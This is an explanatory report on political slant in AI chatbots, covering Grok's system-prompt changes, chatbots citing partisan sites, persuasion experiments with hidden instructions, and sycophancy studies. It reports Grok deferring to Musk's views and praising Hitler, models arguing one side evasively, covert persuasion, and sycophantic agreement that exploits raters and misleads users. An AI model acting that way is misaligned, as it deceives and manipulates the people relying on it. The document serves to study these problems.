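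xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes the company as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI reversed the change, promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts. It had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

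xAI didn't say who was responsible. The day before, Musk had shared a post claiming that a display of white crosses in South Africa stood for murdered white farmers, and Grok had corrected it, explaining that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. Gizmodo speculates that Musk ordered the change, but concedes that it has no proof and that employees could have acted on their own.

Two months later, xAI deliberately changed Grok's politics. In June, Grok had said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been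 more violent since 2016, but under a July prompt that called for "politically incorrect" answers, it said the left had been.

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A system prompt is quick and easy to change, but xAI evidently couldn't use it to move every answer in the same direction.

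The "politically incorrect" instruction also led Grok to praise Adolf Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler", which xAI presumably didn't want. The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when people asked what it thought about a controversial topic. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for its company's or Musk's views instead. If this account is right, Grok deferred to its owner though no one had told it to. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the company said deferring to Musk was wrong for an AI meant to seek the truth.

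### The pages a search returns

Campaigns that can't write a chatbot's system prompt can still publish pages for it to find. Before the American midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how chatbots handled such pages, and it published the results in Politico in September 2026. It gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites made to look like local news, six on each side. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. The wording of 7.7% of the answers mentioned one of these sites and no other source.

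The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so the difference between Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%) is only two answers. The prompts involved the sites under study, so the rate for ordinary election questions may well be lower. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

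Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A search tool with no political preference would return more pages from the side that publishes more, so the gap may not reflect a political slant in the chatbots.

NPR found a similar network in October. ChatGPT cited it in 19 responses about competitive House races, or about half of those tested, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting them, so a company can apparently do something about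 the problem.

A single person can have this kind of influence too. Ben Torres Ezrick controls the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which Microsoft's Copilot cited the site in 75% of answers about the election and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

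Traditional search has the same weakness. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that search engines failed more often than chatbots, for example by repeating a false narrative as true. For the most part, both cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate. But a list of search results at least shows other sources, while a chatbot may blend a partisan page into a single confident answer.

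What a chatbot finds on the web depends partly on the chatbot, as an October 2026 study by the research studio Convovo shows. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 midterm races, and told them not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't just naming the likely winner.

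Grok's search results included posts from X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that when the researchers cut off its web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Its recommendations therefore seem to depend heavily on what it retrieves. But GPT could search the same web and came to the opposite conclusion, so the model or its search tool must help determine which pages influence the answer.

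These percentages exaggerate how partisan the models are in ordinary use. If a model leans slightly toward one party in every race, a forced choice between two candidates can turn that lean into a nearly unanimous result. OpenAI also objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

### Did anyone intend it?

Vice President JD Vance says that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance makes a possible exception for Musk, the one builder "who's been caught doing it". Both assume that builders can give their models the politics they want.

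In 2025, Musk often couldn't get Grok to lean the way he wanted. It contradicted him about the crosses and about political violence, and a third of its answers moved left while xAI was trying to move it right. Musk complained about Grok in public, which he would have had little reason to do if models simply amplified their owners' aims. The Times also found that a version of Grok for businesses, which ran without xAI's political instructions, was much more neutral and answered similarly to ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that most of Grok's rightward slant at that point came from those instructions.

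By the summer of 2026, xAI had probably moved Grok's slant from the prompt into the model's training. Bruinsma and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 through a developer interface, probably without the instructions in xAI's own app, and it was still more conservative than the other five models on migration, crime and gender. However, they used different questions from the Times. Begeek also reports that the Convovo researchers noticed hidden extra instructions in some of their requests to Grok, so a test through a developer interface may still include xAI's prompts.

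Other tests from 2026 show a weaker slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its scores varied nearly four times as much as most other models'. That variation would be consistent with the company having shifted Grok on some subjects but not others.

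The other models' left-leaning scores are harder to attribute to anyone's aim. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want their models to be even-handed, and they publish tests meant to show progress. That the slant came from the training text and the raters, and the companies have only partly removed it, is a simpler explanation than that they secretly prefer it. If so, the slant is a directional tendency in the full sense, since neither the users nor the developer asked for it.

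The Chinese government wrote state media scripts to influence people, and American chatbots now pass some of that influence on to anyone who asks about China in Chinese. This furthers the government's aim by reaching more people, as the amplification view would predict. But the government didn't direct these models, and their developers probably didn't want the effect. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments will start to pursue it deliberately. The people behind the Ballot Brief and the imitation local news sites already publish with a political purpose, and they need no access to the model to do it.

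When a developer succeeds in deliberately giving a model a leaning, the amplification view holds for the developer but not for the user, because the model is amplifying the developer's aims. xAI can shift most of Grok's answers by changing its prompt. Someone who asks Grok a neutral question then gets an answer with a slant they didn't choose and usually can't see, and the slant has the same effect on them whether or not xAI intended it.

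Whether a lean is intended matters more for how long it lasts. Nobody is likely to correct an unintended lean until someone measures it, whereas a company can reverse a deliberate one overnight, as xAI did several times in July 2025. Outsiders can easily miss such changes. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because the February conversations had been saved, and Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

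## Do these leanings move users who did not ask to be persuaded?

The audits of Grok, GPT and the other models measured only what the models write. A resident who gets a slanted answer about the tram may skim it, disagree with it or forget it. To find out whether slanted answers change minds, researchers need experiments where the model isn't told to persuade, or where users don't know that it was. These are much rarer than experiments on overt persuasion.

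### Models with no side to argue

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very similar to the three-group tram experiment. In it, 616 people in Britain rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, for about ten minutes. In two groups, the researchers told the model to maintain one of the two positions if it was tenable, but never told it to persuade anyone. In a third group, they gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

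Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model held that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it held the opposite one. The part of the shift that followed the model's position is therefore (0.96 + 0.38)/2 = 0.67 points. The lean toward "not far enough", whichever position the model held, is (0.96 − 0.38)/2 = 0.29 points. When the model had no position, people moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough", about as large a shift as the lean, which is consistent with a directional tendency.

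The model also argued the two sides differently. When its position was "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%. In the other groups, those figures were at most 66% and 27%. With people who disagreed with it, the model addressed their reasons in 24.5% of conversations when its position was "too far", compared with 82.7% when its position was "not far enough". Participants didn't seem to notice, since they found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took.

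These results don't prove that GPT-4o is biased in favour of feminism. Frantzi and colleagues point out that there may simply be fewer coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far, so a human speaker would struggle with that side too. Participants may also have been reluctant to tell researchers that feminism has gone too far, because feminism has considerable social approval. The shift with no assigned position is harder to explain by one side being difficult to argue, but even a fair summary can move people if it tells them something new. The study covered one topic and one model, so it can't separate these explanations.

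*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drift with three other models in an experiment during the 2024 American presidential campaign. In it, 695 registered voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, while another 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone. Before and after, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show which way they leaned.

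Compared with the control group, people moved toward Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Among those who talked with a model, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, largely because about a quarter of the initially neutral participants came to favour him. Support for Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6 points among Trump supporters and stayed at about 93 among Biden supporters. Biden supporters had as much room to move toward Trump as Trump supporters had to move toward Biden, so the limits of the scale can't explain why only one group moved.

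The models' slant may not explain the change in people's views either. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest estimated effect even though its replies favoured Biden the least, but the differences in effect between models were small enough to be due to chance. Potter and colleagues say they can't tell which aspect of the conversations changed people's minds.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that default leanings have little effect, as the amplification view predicts. In a preregistered experiment, American voters discussed a policy issue with a model that the researchers had either told to argue one side or left to converse naturally. On average, people moved 3.5 percentage points toward the position that the researchers had previously measured for that model, but this shift came from the conversations in which the model had been assigned a side. When the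 model had no instructions, the researchers detected no effect, and they could rule out any effect large enough to meet the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful one.

The experiment could have missed a default push because it measured positions mainly through role-played answers. If those answers are a poor guide to how a model explains a policy in conversation, the model may have pushed people in a direction the experiment wasn't measuring. A simpler explanation for the lack of a detected push is that ordinary conversations about policy change few minds, and that those about feminism in Britain and the 2024 election were exceptions.

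### Bias or better information?

A change of mind after a neutral conversation can be good if the user has learned something. To judge this, researchers need some idea of how people's views would change if they learned about an issue in a fair way. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using deliberative polls for this. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then survey them again.

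Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed a group of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel as a control.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the discussions seems to have caused the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

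That is reassuring, but it is a claim about averages, so a model could follow the polls on most proposals and still push people the wrong way on a few. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard isn't perfectly neutral, because experts choose what goes into the briefing materials. A model trained on similar mainstream sources might share any slant in those materials. About half of the proposals also concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject on which a chatbot may not be impartial.

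The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged. A deliberative poll makes people listen to opponents, whereas each participant in the AI study talked alone with a model. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may also have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

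The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though audits have found large differences in what models write. The slant in Grok's answers may matter less than it appears to if Grok moves people in the same way as GPT-5, but the study is weak evidence that it does. It used Grok 4, an earlier version than the one in the Swedish audit, and it left out immigration, one of the subjects on which Grok had stood out. With only about 43 people discussing each topic with each model, it could also have missed modest differences. Comparing the models with each other won't reveal a lean that all six share, though the comparison with deliberative polls might.

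### Slants that users can't see

Other researchers have given a model a strong slant without telling its users. These experiments show what might happen to someone who asks an innocent question if a product were badly slanted by default, or if an operator had an agenda. They don't measure any product's default behaviour.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Participants used it to learn about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act (a law against wildlife trafficking). Most participants (81%) began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked the model for its opinion.

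People tended to move toward the model's side, even when it wasn't their party's. Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to the conservative topics than Democrats who used the neutral version, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable to them. Republicans who used the conservative version didn't become detectably more favourable to these topics, probably because they already supported them.

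On the two topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version also shifted people in both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version shifted them no further. The model may lean liberal by default, or people may have liked the policies once they knew what they were, since few would have had a settled view of the Lacey Act.

In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services and asked the model for feedback on their budget. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The versions used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as fairness in the liberal version and security in the conservative one.

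Recognising the slant didn't seem to reduce its effect. About 54% of the people who used a slanted version identified it as biased, and they moved about as much as those who hadn't. The groups were small, though, and people who notice a bias may differ in other ways from people who don't.

People who use writing assistants are already trying to say what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

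Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two more experiments on a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays while GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 suggested ways to continue their sentences (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first experiment, the suggestions all favoured standardised testing in schools. People who saw them ended up almost half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments in a list had less effect.

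Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the autocomplete suggestions shifted their views. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who received suggestions considered them "reasonable and balanced". In the second experiment, which covered subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

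*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It describes how people who write with AI stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones the model presents. Someone can reject a suggestion and still spend the next minute thinking about the point it raised. Williams-Ceci mentions other possible explanations, including that people infer their opinions from what they have just written, and says the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between the explanations.

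As when a developer chooses a slant, the AI amplified the aims of the researchers but not those of the writers, who were trying to express their own views. The effects may be much weaker in ordinary use. The suggestions all favored one side of a single issue, and the researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing task.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Short experiments make sure people spend time on a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. They built a chatbot platform with web search and voice conversations, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They recruited registered voters by email in California, Florida and South Dakota.

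Participants first used the platform for four weeks to get used to it. Those who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences over. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The model was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, the 632 people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about UBI.

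The researchers tried to make persuasion easy. They chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

| Average shift toward the side the model argued | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
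|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One overt conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, and about the same effect, on a five-point scale, as the slanted writing suggestions. The stealth effect was only just statistically significant, and the one-point change in support for the monthly payment could easily be due to chance.

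The effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the model had mentioned UBI to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which almost doubled that share. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned UBI, and the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

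This accounts for only part of the difference. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the argument, the estimated effect on those who did was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. The stealth arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in overt conversations. Models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, so we should expect a passing remark to persuade much less.

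The researchers ran a separate experiment to check whether the models were simply bad at arguing about universal basic income (UBI). A single conversation in which the model argued against people's views shifted those views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

A side experiment on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions work much better when the user is already discussing the subject. Before the UBI study began, the researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. They secretly instructed one version to argue that social media benefits mental health and another to give a balanced account. The first version moved people by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the second. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and by about nine weeks it was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment wasn't preregistered, but it is closer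 than the UBI study to the case of the resident, who asks about the tram directly, so a slanted chatbot could argue its side from the start.

### The model favoured one side

The instructions to persuade people for and against UBI were mirror images, but the models didn't carry them out equally. People the model was meant to persuade in favour of UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those it was meant to persuade against it. The arguments against UBI often began by acknowledging its supposed benefits, while the arguments in favour often left out its drawbacks.

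The researchers had tried to make the model raise UBI about as often when it was in favour as when it was against. In early tests, their first draft of the instructions led the model to raise it in 8 of 40 conversations (20%) when in favour and 2 of 40 (5%) when against. They revised the wording until the rates were 30% and 23%, but the gap widened again in the first week of the real experiment, when 29% of one group and 16% of the other encountered the subject.

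This may have affected the results. Stealth persuasion moved opponents of UBI toward it by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.022. Split the same way as the tram results, these figures give a steerable part of about 0.04 and a lean of about 0.02 toward UBI. The overt conversation moved supporters by 0.42 and opponents by 0.22, so supporters weren't harder to persuade. The lean in the stealth experiment therefore more likely came from what the models said than from differences between the two groups. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and the stealth figures are small enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

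The unequal number of mentions is much clearer. It is a directional tendency, since it persisted when the researchers reversed the instruction, but it isn't necessarily political. A chatbot can naturally suggest UBI to a user who is worried about losing their job, whereas a warning against a policy nobody has mentioned sounds odd. A company that gave its chatbot equally worded instructions for and against a policy could therefore end up promoting it.

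### Could small effects add up?

Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A chatbot with two million users in the state would reach that number by changing the votes of 1% of them. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

But the margin of error on their one-point estimate runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the expected one, and they chose the policy because opinions on it should be easy to change. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. The large number of users also matters only if chatbots push them in the same direction. The effects of Grok and GPT would partly cancel out if the two leaned toward different parties, though American readers judged that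 most of the models they rated leaned toward the same one.

A model's ordinary slant could affect more conversations than the UBI instruction did, because it can influence answers on many subjects. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, compared with the 3.4% of conversations that mentioned UBI. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A political slant could also run through a whole answer instead of one or two sentences.

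A model's slants on different subjects can favor different parties. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Someone who discussed all four with it might change their mind about each and still vote as before. On most issues, though, the models were to the left of the median American voter, so their slants would not fully cancel out.

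Frantzi and colleagues argue that if one short conversation can measurably change opinions, daily use could have a substantial cumulative effect. The UBI experiment found no sign of this. Its weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations and didn't rise over time. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings to bring up UBI heard more arguments about it but were no more persuaded.

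This evidence against a build-up is weaker than it sounds. Nearly half of the people who ever encountered the subject first encountered it in the last three of the eight weeks. Each weekly estimate also had a margin of error of nearly ±0.04, which is larger than the final effect, so a slow rise could have gone unnoticed. Participants in the top third for number of openings heard only about one more persuasive argument over the whole period than those in the bottom third (1.87 compared with 0.78).

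Fading limits the total effect of repeated persuasion. The social media effect kept about 60% of its size after three weeks, which is equivalent to keeping 84% each week (0.84³ ≈ 0.6). If someone had a conversation on the same subject every week, and each was as persuasive as the first, the total effect would approach 1 + 0.84 + 0.84² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.84), which is about six times the effect of a single conversation. At that level, each week's gain would only replace what had faded.

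Few people discuss one political subject that often. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform, so a typical user with ten conversations a week would discuss it about once every 33 weeks, and by then the effect of the previous conversation would be almost gone. At the rate in the Anthropic figures, the same user would discuss politics or social issues roughly every 12 days. Accumulation is therefore more plausible for a broad lean than for a slant on one issue, and most plausible for people who discuss politics with a chatbot all the time. Velez and colleagues note that these are likely to be the most politically engaged users, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

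A company might also lose users if it pushed harder. The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Because the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot regularly, the experiment can't show how many would have left without payment.

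The researchers also wrote the UBI instruction, which had the model argue against each person's existing view. It therefore pushed people in opposite directions, while a default slant would push everyone the same way. A more direct test would randomly assign people to use Grok or ChatGPT for several months, with no added instructions, and compare how their views changed.

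## What happens to beliefs when a model tends to agree with its user?

Suppose one resident thinks a proposed tram is a waste of money, a neighbour thinks it is long overdue, and the same chatbot tells each of them that they are right. This sycophancy is a tendency of the model, since it appears with users who never asked for agreement, but each user's opinion determines which side the model takes. It therefore doesn't fit neatly into either amplifying users' aims or pushing beliefs in the model's own direction.

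### How training rewards agreement

People tend to like answers that agree with them, and post-training can make a model strongly inclined to give such answers, just as it can amplify raters' political preferences. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as answers that exploit evaluators' quirks to look better without being better.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list other possible causes. A model may treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to confirm it, or it may favour examples that fit what the user has already written. They also cite tests of seven model families, in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

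Agreeing with what a user says is different from flattering them. A chatbot can praise a user's question and then explain that their budget figure is wrong, or it can confirm the wrong figure in a flat tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that a model can even validate a user while contradicting them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it has rejected their statement but endorsed their conduct.

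### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training gone wrong in this way is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

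The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and didn't work out how much each change had contributed.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the new model's sycophancy because none of the tests required for release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

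Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and the next day it started restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had produced a tendency it had publicly said it didn't want. Users hadn't explicitly asked for it either. They had pressed a button when they liked an answer, and training turned millions of these approvals into a general habit.

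### Why well-chosen evidence makes people surer

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a chatbot that agrees with its users can mislead even a perfectly careful reasoner, as long as they don't realise that it has picked its evidence to suit them.

Suppose a resident wants to know whether three quarters of tram projects run over budget or one quarter do. The true figure is one quarter, but the resident gives three quarters a 60% chance, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each overspent project the resident hears about should triple those odds, because such a project is three times as likely to turn up if the figure is three quarters. Each project that stayed within budget should divide the odds by three.

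If the chatbot picks four projects at random, the typical result is one overspent project and three that kept to budget. The odds of the wrong answer fall to 1.5 × 3 ÷ 27, or 1 to 6, so the resident gives it only a 14% chance. But if the resident mentions their suspicion and the chatbot picks examples as if it were correct, the typical result is three overspent projects and one that kept to budget. The odds rise to 1.5 × 27 ÷ 3, or 13.5 to 1, and the resident is 93% sure of something false. Every example was real, and the resident's only mistake was to treat them as a random sample.

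The same process can leave the average belief unchanged. Suppose 100 residents all start out 60% confident in the first possibility, and 60 of them voice it while 40 voice the second. After each person sees one example chosen to fit their guess, belief in the first possibility averages about 70% in the larger group and 45% in the smaller one, so the average across all 100 is still 60%. More examples move the two groups further apart without changing the overall average.

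A person with belief *p(h)* in each hypothesis states one of them, *h\**. The chatbot then draws its evidence *d* from *p(d|h\*)*. If people state each hypothesis with probability equal to their belief in it, the evidence they receive has the distribution Σ *p(d|h\*)p(h\*)*, which is what they expected to see before asking. Averaged over that distribution, the updated belief *p(h|d)* equals *p(h)*. The evidence reflects people's existing expectations, but they treat it as new information.

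The result depends on people voicing each possibility in proportion to their belief in it. If all 100 residents voiced the one they thought more likely, their average belief in it would rise from 60% to about 70% after one example. An agreeable chatbot would then strengthen whichever mistake was already more common.

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence that obeyed the rule, stated a guess, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the model chose the second and third sequences.

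| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default GPT-5.1, then, affected people about as much as a version told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the researchers told the model to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. Praise therefore didn't seem to be what held people back in the default group.

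People given random sequences mostly learned that they were wrong. About 70% of that group still hadn't found the rule at the end, and they had lost most of their confidence. That is better than becoming surer of a wrong answer, but it is unpleasant, which may help explain why users don't reward it. The default result could also arise without agreement, because 8-10-12 is an obvious sequence to offer after 2-4-6 whatever the participant has guessed. People also care little about their guesses in a number puzzle, so the effect on political beliefs could be larger or smaller.

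### Would honesty or a warning be enough?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test two obvious remedies. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim, states an opinion, hears one piece of evidence in reply, updates correctly, and repeats this up to 100 times. A sycophantic reply gives the evidence that best supports the opinion the user just stated. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

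This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always tried to please and could make things up. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened more often than with the impartial chatbot.

Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but not to the level seen with an impartial chatbot, because it could still choose which facts to mention. This is paltering again, though nobody in the simulation intends to mislead. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. Warned users quickly learned to ignore a chatbot that nearly always agreed with them, but remained vulnerable to one that agreed only some of the time. When the researchers combined both remedies, selected true facts misled warned users more often than made-up ones had, probably because selection is harder to detect.

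The simulated user can't talk to friends, read a newspaper or leave the chat, so these rates don't predict what happens to real people. But the simulations show that careful reasoning isn't enough to protect someone who relies on a single source that reacts to their opinions.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues measured how often models take the user's side in personal matters, where there is usually no fact to check. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. For general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. These differences appear to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87% for general requests.

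The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The finding held when the researchers used the judgements of paid crowdworkers instead of those of Reddit users, who may be unusually harsh.

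Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how sycophantic answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either affirmed their conduct or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those who talked with the affirming model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked with the disapproving one. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

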